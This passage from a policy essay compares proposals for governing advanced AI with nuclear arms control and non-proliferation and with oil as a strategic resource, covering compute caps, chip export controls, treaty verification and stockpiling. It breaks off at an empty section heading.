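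The drafters would therefore also ban research into more capable general AI, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about it.

The nuclear precedent gives much less support to the plan's research ban. SALT and INF negotiators could ignore what engineers knew, because that knowledge posed no threat without missiles. Governments have kept nuclear research secret to stop others from learning it, but that is easier than getting rivals to stop doing their own research. A cap without the research ban would still gain some time. The drafters think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be long enough. A single discovery could also use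 up much of that time. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

### Declaring runs and pacing development

The drafters do not expect governments to sign all this soon, so they propose starting with transparency and adding limits later. An early step could be a duty to declare large training runs before they start, without any promise to stop them. Parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty exchanged similar information, giving each other inventories of their large warships and notice when they replaced one.

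Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend confidence-building measures of this sort, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Declarations would ease Fearon's problem of private information, since each government would have a better idea of how fast the other was moving. But they could also frighten a government into moving faster. The MIRI draft would require declarations to include all the training code and data, which companies guard closely. A declaration of only the size, date and place of a run would be far easier to accept.

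In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic and its rivals must improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He did not ask for a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

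Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he expected research to continue at the same speed while companies withheld new abilities from the public. That would protect the public from some misuse but do little to slow a race between governments, which care about what a rival has in its laboratories.

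Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of Chinese hands. The plan's obvious weakness as an offer to China is that Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind while the restrictions it most resents stayed in place. In return it would get a lower risk of disaster, which is worth a lot only if Chinese leaders think the risk is high. Amodei concedes that coordination with authoritarian governments would be much harder than the other steps. He also lacks his own government's support. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary actions that Anthropic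 had taken towards them.

Rivals can also begin without a joint agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) recommends graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, a Cold War idea in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps pressing the others to match it. McNamara, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first. That seems unpromising because the EU is well behind in AI, so its restraint would give the United States and China little reason to respond. The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI over evaluators fits the idea better, because each company worries about the other as a rival.

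### Objections and replies

States have banned some weapons before anyone used them in war, including lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, but many people doubt that governments will limit AI before it has caused a catastrophe, as the atomic bomb did at Hiroshima. Even Hiroshima did not lead to limits quickly, since SALT came 27 years later, after the two superpowers had reached a stalemate. Scharre and Lamberth's explanation of the laser ban is not encouraging for AI. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers because they were still allowed lasers that dazzle people temporarily. The bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the moon likewise held because there was little military reason to put them there.

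AI has had smaller scares, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack helped to change Amodei's mind, and he warned that within six to twelve months more powerful agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. So far governments have responded by setting up an incident channel but have not set any limits. The MIRI drafters argue that waiting for a disaster would also make limiting AI harder. Once a model exists that is dangerous merely to run, governments have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained, which requires much more intrusive checks.

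A second difficulty is that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons and kept tight control of them. McNamara concludes that some nuclear lessons apply to AI, but he thinks this difference matters a good deal. The US government depends on companies for its lead in AI and so hesitates to regulate them strictly. The scientists who advised on nuclear safeguards mostly worked on government programmes, while many AI experts have money at stake.

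States have nevertheless made private firms obey treaties. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that bound American companies to it. Congress had earlier amended the Clean Air Act to carry out an international ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Limits on AI may be harder to pass, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell their most advanced models, while chemical weapons were not a significant business for chemical companies. However, a company that would like to slow down but fears its competitors has reason to welcome a rule that binds them all.

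Fujimoto and Benz's history also suggests that serious arms control began only once the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States. The United States is ahead in AI, so it may see no reason to accept limits, while China may refuse any that keep it behind. The gap may be small, though. The MIRI drafters estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

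Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that the parties to an arms control agreement don't have to be equal. They cite the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War, and the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted nuclear limits in return for sanctions relief. Versailles is weak evidence, since the victors imposed it and Germany cheated. The Cold War treaties are better evidence. SALT left the Soviet Union with more launchers while the United States had more warheads and bombers, and under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

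Rivals don't have to want the same thing from a treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, distinguishes three reasons for signing one: to get rid of weapons, to make a standoff less dangerous, and to gain an advantage. The most successful agreements have served several of these purposes at once. Washington might sign an AI cap to preserve its lead, and Beijing might sign it to stop that lead from growing. Such a deal may not last once one side decides it has lost out. In the 1920s the United States and Britain held Japan to six tons of large warships for every ten of their own, and Japan later cheated.

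Slow negotiation is a further problem. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty took nine years of on-and-off talks. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a compute threshold written at the start of such talks would be almost 20,000 times too high by the time of signing. Negotiators would have to leave the number until last and make it easy to change. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

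Finally, nuclear arms control is in decline. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Arms control is hard to recommend to China when the United States and Russia have let their own agreements lapse.

Egel and Vaynman, writing before New START expired, argued that bad relations and broken promises don't rule out arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on SALT during détente, but they negotiated the INF Treaty when relations were tense. The United States negotiated that treaty despite knowing that the Soviet Union had built a radar that violated the ABM Treaty and had encrypted missile test data it was supposed to share under SALT II. A treaty can also do lasting good before it ends, as the INF Treaty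 did by eliminating nearly 2,700 missiles.

This defence works less well for AI. A country that leaves a missile treaty needs years to build up a new force, which gives its rivals time to respond. Under the MIRI draft, the chips would stay in their data centres, so a country that withdrew could start a banned training run the same day and finish it within months. If the chips and the factories that make them were dismantled, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the draft rejects this option so that people can keep using existing AI. It relies on inspection and the threat of enforcement to deter anyone from breaking the limits.

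## The case for stopping the spread, as with nuclear materials

Strong states seldom agree to limit their own best weapons. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reviews the arms control treaties signed since the mid-nineteenth century and finds no clear case in which major powers limited a powerful military technology that they could not replace with another. It does not count the ABM Treaty, because missile defences barely worked in 1972 and the United States withdrew once they looked more promising. Strong states accept non-proliferation more readily because it lets them keep what they have. Its failure would also do them less harm, since the tenth country to get the bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first did.

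Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than experts expected. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that President Kennedy had warned of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more use nuclear power. Supporters of non-proliferation for AI hope for a similar result, in which a few countries can build the most advanced systems and everyone else can use them.

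### From the Baruch Plan to Atoms for Peace

The first attempt at nuclear control was much bolder than today's system. In March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, a group of American advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work itself. The advisers rejected letting each country run its own nuclear industry under inspection, because the same mines and enrichment plants can serve reactors or weapons, and inspectors would forever be arguing with governments about what a plant was for. Under their proposal, any country caught running its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its explanation.

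Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and work out controls later.

Each proposal would have left one side exposed while it was being carried out. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to open its uranium deposits to foreigners and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it may not have been the only obstacle. Robichaud quotes Gromyko's recollection, some forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and was sure that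 Truman would not give up his. Truman insisted, against Oppenheimer's advice, that the Soviets would never build a bomb, but they tested one in August 1949.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments should reconsider an international monopoly for AI. Monitors would only need to check that nobody else was building advanced systems, which is less intrusive than judging what each system is for. But a monopoly would require countries to hand over much more than the 1946 proposal for nuclear energy would have, because nuclear energy had no commercial industry then and AI already has a very large one.

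After the monopoly plan failed, President Eisenhower used his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953 to propose an international agency that would spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The United States began supplying other countries with research reactors, fuel and training. According to Röhrlich, Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its dangers, draw public attention away from the bomb, and shape the new order before others did.

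The programme made the problem worse for a time. Countries began sharing nuclear technology well before effective checks existed, and the trade in civilian equipment gave more countries the means to make bomb fuel. India produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, using heavy water from the United States.

### Safeguards, the treaty and the suppliers

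Eisenhower's agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspections, known as safeguards, work like an audit. A country declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors compare those accounts with their own measurements. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and bombs usually use about 90%. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it aims to detect within a month if that much goes missing. Inspectors can't stop a government from taking the material, but early detection can give other governments time to react.

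An audit of declared material does not find undeclared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in countries that agree to it. About 140 had agreed when Robichaud wrote.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) created a promise for safeguards to enforce. Countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised not to help others get one and to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members promised never to acquire the bomb and to let the IAEA check that they kept their word. In return, they were allowed peaceful nuclear technology and help using it. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), Robichaud says that most countries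 value the IAEA for "the carrots", which range from radiotherapy to help with building power stations.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Exporters also competed for sales, so a buyer that disliked one seller's conditions could try another. India's nuclear test in 1974 frightened the exporters into cooperating. They agreed on a "trigger list" of equipment that they would export only under IAEA safeguards, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are voluntary, but members write them into their own export laws.

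After 1974 only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons of their own, and South Africa later dismantled its six. Export controls can't explain all of this, since Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb despite being poor. Robichaud thinks the main reason is that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building a bomb. The controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, while sanctions and the threat of attack made building one riskier. Countries allied with the United States or the Soviet Union had less need for a bomb because they were already protected. Over time, most governments also came to see having the bomb as disreputable.

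### Chips in the place of uranium

The plan for AI copies these arrangements fairly closely.

| Nuclear arrangement | Proposed AI version | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Control of enriched uranium and plutonium | Control of advanced chips | Chips emit no radiation and have many more harmless uses |
| Inspectors at reactors and enrichment plants | Inspectors at data centres | Training uses up no material that inspectors could find missing |
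| Help with reactors and nuclear medicine | Access to advanced models | The supplier can withdraw access at once |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Joint export controls by chip-producing countries | There are fewer suppliers, and China wants to become one |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A promise not to build the most advanced models | Most countries want AI, while few wanted the bomb |

TIME's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) presents the nuclear rules as a ready template and proposes controls at every stage, from chipmaking equipment to the finished model. Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in that they have fewer key suppliers. A 2019 count found between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI,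 an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the American chip controls of October 2022 as the start of a non-proliferation regime. It proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" as the equivalent of the NPT, with an international agency to do the monitoring.

A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium, because it isn't used up by the work it does. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can compare the uranium that goes in with the uranium that comes out, and a gap suggests that someone has diverted some. Counting the chips at a data centre wouldn't show whether they had been used to forecast the weather or to train a banned model, so inspectors would need other ways to find out.

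Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained to CyberScoop how countries could be offered access to AI models in return for accepting controls, as they are offered reactor technology under nuclear agreements. Governments would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train models, and monitor who trains the most capable ones. Countries that accepted these rules would get easier access to those models for peaceful work such as scientific discovery, but not for making biological weapons. The developer would keep the weights and provide access over the internet so that it could watch for misuse.

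This has an important advantage over Atoms for Peace, which is that access can be withdrawn. Canada could not take back the reactor that India used for its bomb, but a company can close an account. The weakness, as Scharre acknowledged, is that a single person can leak the model. He was speaking in 2023, when the leading laboratories had been moving away from releasing their weights. A government that dislikes the conditions can now download one of China's open-weight models instead, and that option weakens the offer even if the model isn't the best available.

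### "Chips for Peace" and "NPT+"

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) sets out the fullest version of this bargain. It proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group whose members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits and keep high-risk systems from non-members.

These three commitments are meant to support one another. Sharing rewards countries for accepting regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting those who accept it. A central body would write safety standards for catastrophic risks only. Each government would apply them at home, because O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international agency regulate their AI companies directly. The body's experts and other member countries would check compliance, and a country that broke the rules could lose access to chips and models.

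O'Keefe expects the arrangement to look at first like COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the communist countries during the Cold War to hold the Soviet Union back. The NPT was different because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it together, since both wanted fewer nuclear-armed countries. An arrangement like COCOM would leave China with a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and O'Keefe concedes that if China succeeded, this would seriously weaken the plan unless China were a member. He leaves open whether to admit it.

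The NPT+ proposal of Emery-Xu and colleagues gives the leading powers a clearer role. It would limit advanced AI to a small club, which could include China. Members would reach an understanding about how they may use the technology, and countries outside the club would receive economic help. Members would not have to open their laboratories to each other, because the main checks would be on goods crossing borders.

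They expect such a regime to weaken over time. Companies in member countries want to sell to countries outside it, and their governments become less strict once the danger seems to have passed. After the Cold War ended, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM. Powerful members also make exceptions for friendly countries. The United States put little pressure on Pakistan over its nuclear programme in the 1980s, when it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to let members sell to India, which had never signed the NPT.

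A larger problem is that NPT+ does little about competition among its members. The superpowers could eventually cap their nuclear arsenals because, once each was sure it could retaliate after any attack, more warheads added little. Improvements in AI may not lose their value in this way. If each one remains valuable enough to justify taking risks, members will keep racing, and keeping other countries out will only reduce the number of places where an accident could happen. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore stop short of recommending NPT+ outright, because they think it is too early to choose among it, inspected limits and an international monopoly.

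### How far the comparison holds

Sastry and colleagues concede two weaknesses, that chips give off no radiation and that anyone can copy released weights. The second seems much worse. Governments can partly compensate for the first by keeping records of each chip from the factory onwards, but an inventory wouldn't reveal that a file had been copied, because the original would still be there. The nuclear rules also survived some serious leaks. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but his customers still had to build and run the plants, which took years, and Libya gave up before it had enriched a useful amount of uranium. Someone who steals an advanced model needs only enough chips to run it.

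Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear rules amount to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They think plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition and chips do not. Smugglers already take advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

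The contrast between nuclear materials and AI chips is probably overstated. Uranium ore is fairly common, but countries lacked the industry to enrich it, which Pakistan built with stolen designs. The nuclear cartel never fully stopped the spread either, and it succeeded because few governments tried hard to get round it. Almost every government wants AI, and chips earn money in a way that bomb fuel doesn't, so a chip cartel would face far more pressure from buyers and from its own members' companies.

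Horowitz and Kahn also point out that the military value of the bomb is close to all-or-nothing. Even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, so keeping a country just short of one achieves most of the aim of non-proliferation. The value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with performance, and a country held a year or two behind the leaders can still use it for logistics, intelligence and most business purposes. Controls on chips would give a government more time, but it would have to decide how to use that time.

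But if a little less AI is only a little less useful, an imperfect control still does some good, whereas one failure in the nuclear system produces another nuclear power. Some dangers from AI may also have a threshold. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is very different from one that almost can, and non-proliferation would make most sense for abilities of that kind. Horowitz and Kahn say it is still uncertain whether such risks are real. They also consider it unproven, though possible, that superintelligence would give its inventor a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons.

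Critics also say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, while AI has none. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts that bombs and large AI models both need scarce physical inputs, but argues that this line makes nuclear non-proliferation much easier. Röhrlich disagrees about the history. She writes that most nuclear crises were arguments about where the line was, and that governments drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiation.

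The treaty supports her argument. When diplomats wrote the NPT, both superpowers were studying how to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and Article V promised other members a share of the benefits. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, a category hardly anyone accepts now. The IAEA's threshold for highly enriched uranium, 20% uranium-235, is also a convention. The 2015 agreement with Iran set a much lower limit of 3.67%, after years of argument over whether Iran should enrich uranium at all.

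Röhrlich's reply shows that AI negotiators need not wait for a natural boundary. They could agree on a boundary, such as a compute threshold, and revise it. Nuclear negotiators, however, could place their line on a physical scale that doesn't change. Reactor fuel enriched to 4% can't explode, and a bomb needs the same enrichment as it did in 1945. A compute threshold would have to keep falling as algorithms improved. A model that helps to design vaccines may also help to design a pathogen, so where to draw the line would depend largely on who is using the model.

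### Haves and have-nots

The NPT allows nuclear weapons only to countries that had tested one before 1 January 1967. India, which first tested in 1974, has long called this discrimination. Many members without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm, since it has no timetable and thousands of warheads remain.

Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that NPT+ would create the same division and see no way to avoid it entirely. The division would probably cause more resentment with AI than it does with nuclear weapons, because a country can grow rich without nuclear weapons, as Japan and Germany did, but one that can't obtain enough chips may fall behind in medicine, industry and education as well as defence. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 gave an idea of how such a system might look. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes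 it, the rule sorted all countries into three groups for buying advanced chips, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took full effect.

Supporters hope sharing would make the division tolerable. O'Keefe suggests offering cheap access to advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He wants poorer countries to help design the programme from the start, because many of them feel the IAEA gave less help than it promised. He also warns against giving away chips or weights that a country could keep after breaking the agreement. CNAS (2025) has since recommended that Washington support useful AI applications abroad, partly so that other countries feel less need for advanced computing power of their own.

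The value of this offer is unclear. Countries needed help with nuclear power because it required scarce expertise and enormous investment, but AI companies are already eager to sell to them. Robichaud told CyberScoop that he liked the idea of an agency to spread the benefits of AI but could not yet see why the market would fail to do so. Access to a model also leaves the customer dependent on the supplier. A foreign company or government could cut off that access within hours, whereas a power reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it.

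## The case for treating AI inputs like oil

For a century, oil importers have depended on foreign suppliers who can cut them off. Exporters formed a cartel to keep prices high, importers built reserves to outlast a cutoff, and the two sides traded oil for money or protection. People who compare AI with oil expect governments to bargain over chips, and perhaps data, in similar ways.

### What makes an asset strategic

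Governments have long called goods "strategic" without agreeing on what the word means. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a test that multiplies three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how much the asset adds to a country's economic or military strength. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and seller. Firms and individual branches of the armed forces tend to neglect externalities, which gives the state a reason to step in. Nationalization is the degree to which the externality affects one country and not its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

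Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores close to zero on any of them isn't strategic. Machine guns are important, but almost any country can make or buy them without special government help. Basic medical research is important and benefits many people who didn't pay for it, but those people include citizens of rival countries.

Ding and Dafoe distinguish three kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics. The cumulative logic applies to industries where experience and scale keep adding to the leaders' advantage. Chinese aircraft engine makers, for instance, still trailed the best foreign firms despite government support.

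The infrastructure logic applies to technologies that improve many other activities, as railways did in nineteenth-century America. Whoever pays for such a technology receives only part of the benefit, so firms and armed services invest too little in it. Germany had an early lead in radar, but its navy did not share the work with its air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off to meet them.

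The dependency logic applies to essential goods with few suppliers and few substitutes. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. A British blockade stopped the shipments during the war, and Germany might have lost much earlier if it had not developed synthetic nitrogen.

Oil fits all three logics. A few producers dominate the industry, oil improved nearly every other industry and every branch of the armed forces, and an enemy can interrupt the supply. Chips fit them too. Only a few firms can afford the research and the factories, better chips improve everything from robots to radar, and a small group of plants makes the chips that weapons and industry depend on.

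A government that follows one logic may lose out on another. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill wanted the British navy to burn oil because it would make the ships faster and extend their range. But Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries. American controls on chipmaking equipment involve a similar choice. Ding and Dafoe put the American share of that market at around half. Refusing to sell to China exploits China's dependence, but European and Japanese firms may make those sales instead and use the income to get ahead of American firms.

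Ding and Dafoe find all three logics in AI and consider infrastructure the most central. AI can improve a wide range of industries, so its developers can't capture most of the gains. Earlier technologies of this kind also took decades to bring large benefits and needed further inventions. Electric power, for example, spread through factories only after engineers had added the steam turbine to the dynamo. Dependency still gets most of the attention, partly, they argue, because scholars of economic statecraft mostly study trade and financial sanctions.

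If they are right, oil is a good model for the supply of chips but a poor guide to what makes AI valuable. Their concern about underinvestment is less convincing now that companies spend enormous sums on building models, but it still seems reasonable for the slow work of fitting AI into hospitals, factories and armies.

They also warn against calling a whole industry "strategic". In 1986 the United States negotiated limits on imports of machine tools from Japan and other countries, because it feared for its defence industry. Japan dominated only some types, such as grinders for ceramics. New suppliers of other types were appearing in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, and the limits held back these firms, which would have made America less dependent on Japan. A government that treats AI as a single strategic good could make the same mistake.

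### "Compute is like oil"

The comparison between compute and oil is about scarce physical supply. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that compute, like oil, is useful, concentrated, controllable and scarce.

The essay cites company spending as evidence that compute is useful. OpenAI was spending nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Compute is also concentrated, with about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. American export controls show that a government can restrict the supply, though not perfectly. Compute is scarce too, because demand has grown faster than supply. This is the least obvious of the four properties, since the world has far more computing power than it did a few years ago. But after inflation, Nvidia's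 flagship chip cost three times as much as its counterpart of five years earlier.

Better algorithms can cut the cost of training AI. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 for roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS argues that such savings don't reduce demand for chips, because developers spend them on training larger models and serving more customers. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed the same effect in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

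Some critics go further and argue that scarcity helps China. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution wrote that Chinese firms were learning to use chips very efficiently because of the controls, and that China would be formidable once it could also make its own advanced chips. IAPS answers that if a shortage were an advantage, countries would tax imports of AI chips and companies would sell off the ones they have. This is a good answer for most countries but not entirely for China. In 2025 Beijing told its largest technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, presumably accepting less computing power now to depend less on America later.

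The oil comparison also has an advantage over the nuclear one because private companies produce both oil and AI, sell them around the world and rely on long supply chains, whereas nuclear weapons have always belonged to governments. Most governments influence the oil business through licences, taxes, environmental rules and partnerships with companies, and they already treat AI in much the same way. However, oil policy offers little guidance on catastrophic accidents or misuse, which are the main reason anyone proposes to limit the largest models.

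IAPS compares compute with both oil and steelmaking capacity, and steelmaking is arguably the closer match. A chip, like a steel mill, takes money and skill to build and then produces output for years, in the form of calculations rather than steel.

### "Data is the new oil"

The older slogan is about data, and people often use it to argue that China will win. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and the author of *AI Superpowers*, wrote that if data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". China has 1.4 billion people, extensive surveillance and a government that can access companies' records.

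CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, examined in *Messier than Oil* whether producing more data gives a country an advantage in military AI. It concluded that comparing countries by how much raw data they produce is a mistake. Developers have to store, clean and label data for a particular purpose before a system can learn from it, and the country that does this first for a given application has the advantage in that application.

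Commercial data also transfers poorly to military use. Military systems need data from the environments in which they will operate, so a billion online shopping records would not help a drone recognise a tank under snow. CSET judged that China's commercial data was unlikely to give the country an advantage in military operations. It added that newer methods might reduce the need for large amounts of real-world data, although it was unclear whether they would suit military purposes.

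A study of military AI can't show who benefits from data in medicine or advertising. But comparing data to oil has the same basic problem in those fields. Unlike a second barrel of oil, which is worth as much as the first, a second copy of the same data is worth nothing to someone who has the first. Governments do restrict transfers of data abroad, but mostly to protect privacy and security, not to ration supply.

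### Oil, uranium and the inputs to AI

| | Oil | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used up or reusable | Used up at once | Used up slowly in a reactor | Reusable for years | Reusable without limit | Reusable without limit |
| Interchangeable or specific | Mostly interchangeable, within grades | Interchangeable at the same enrichment | Partly; software and servers suit particular chips | Specific to a task | Specific to a model |
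| Flow or stock | Continuous flow | Periodic refuelling; a lasting stock for bombs | Stock that newer chips overtake | Stock that may go out of date | Stock that newer models overtake |
| What concentrates supply | Geology | Know-how and industrial plant | Know-how and industrial plant | Access to people and places | Know-how and compute |
| Countable from outside | Largely | By inspectors | Partly, through sales records and inspection | Hardly | No |

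Outsiders can track oil well. Tankers are hard to hide, and many storage tanks have roofs that float on the oil, so analysts can use satellite images to estimate how full a tank is from the shadow inside it. Satellite images of a data centre show its cooling equipment and power lines, so analysts can guess how many chips it holds, but not their type or use.

Geology protects oil exporters because an importer without oil fields can't create them by spending more on engineers, though it can look for substitutes. Chip exporters depend on know-how, which can spread, as it did with synthetic nitrogen, so they have to keep improving their chips to remain indispensable.

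The difference between a flow and a stock probably matters most for bargaining. Ding and Dafoe distinguish goods that a country must keep buying, such as oil, from finished technologies that it need not, such as nuclear weapons. AI chips fall between the two. A country whose deliveries stop keeps the chips it has, but it gradually falls behind countries that buy newer ones. Rented computing power is much more like oil, because a cloud company can shut out a customer the same day.

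### Producer cartels

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which five oil producers founded in 1960, tries to keep oil prices high by limiting output. Since 1982 it has done this mainly by giving members production quotas. Each member gains from a high price but would gain even more by selling more than its quota while the others kept to theirs. In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia repeatedly cut its own output to make up for members that exceeded their quotas. It gave up in 1985 and raised production, and the price fell by more than half within months.

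Countries that produce chips need a cartel less than oil exporters do, since single companies already dominate several stages of production. Those companies also don't compete with each other the way oil exporters do. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia. If any of them stopped work, the others would soon be in trouble, so each has close to a veto over supply, but none can produce chips alone. OPEC's problem of coordinating competing suppliers arises only at stages with several suppliers, as with the chipmaking equipment that American, European and Japanese firms all sell.

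A chipmaker also loses more by holding back output than an oil exporter does. The exporter can leave oil in the ground and sell it next year, but a chip factory that stands idle for a year permanently loses that year's production, the experience its engineers would have gained, and the money for the next generation of machines. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, rationing chips to exploit the dependency logic undermines the cumulative logic.

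### Reserves

Industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, as the importers' answer to OPEC. Members that import oil must hold reserves equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. Members also agreed to share supplies if one of them lost 7% or more of its normal supply. The agency publishes detailed statistics so that members can judge how bad a shortage is. Members have released oil together in several crises, including the 1991 Gulf War and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

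Reserves help because an oil cutoff hurts an economy immediately. A country that imports a million barrels a day is a million barrels short on the first day, and 90 million barrels in storage give it three months to find other suppliers. Ding and Dafoe describe oil as difficult to stockpile because countries burn so much of it, but stored oil remains useful for years.

A cutoff of chips takes effect much more slowly than a cutoff of oil. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year and deliveries then stop. After three months it has about 84% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, after a year 50%, and after two years 25%. The chips it already runs serve as its reserve, so it has little need to stockpile spare ones.

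Stockpiling chips would also be expensive. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips cost around $3 billion in 2025. If new chips did 40% more work for the same money each year, the same amount of computing would cost about a third as much after three years, and the unused chips would have lost roughly $2 billion in value. They would still need servers, networks, cooling and electricity before anyone could use them, and builders might by then have designed their data centres for newer models. A buyer that expects a permanent cutoff has good reason to buy early, but it would do better to use the chips than to store them.

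Other parts of the supply chain suit reserves better. Refined gallium and rare earths don't become obsolete, and a factory that runs out of one of them may have to stop. In January 2026, the IEA published an analysis of how governments could design reserves of critical minerals.

The agency's other idea, sharing in an emergency, might work better for computing power than it does for oil. Oil has to be shipped, but a data centre in one country can run another country's programs over the internet within minutes. A government could promise its allies computing time after an attack or an earthquake. The allies would have to keep copies of their data abroad in advance, though, and many governments dislike doing that with sensitive data.

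### Pax Silica

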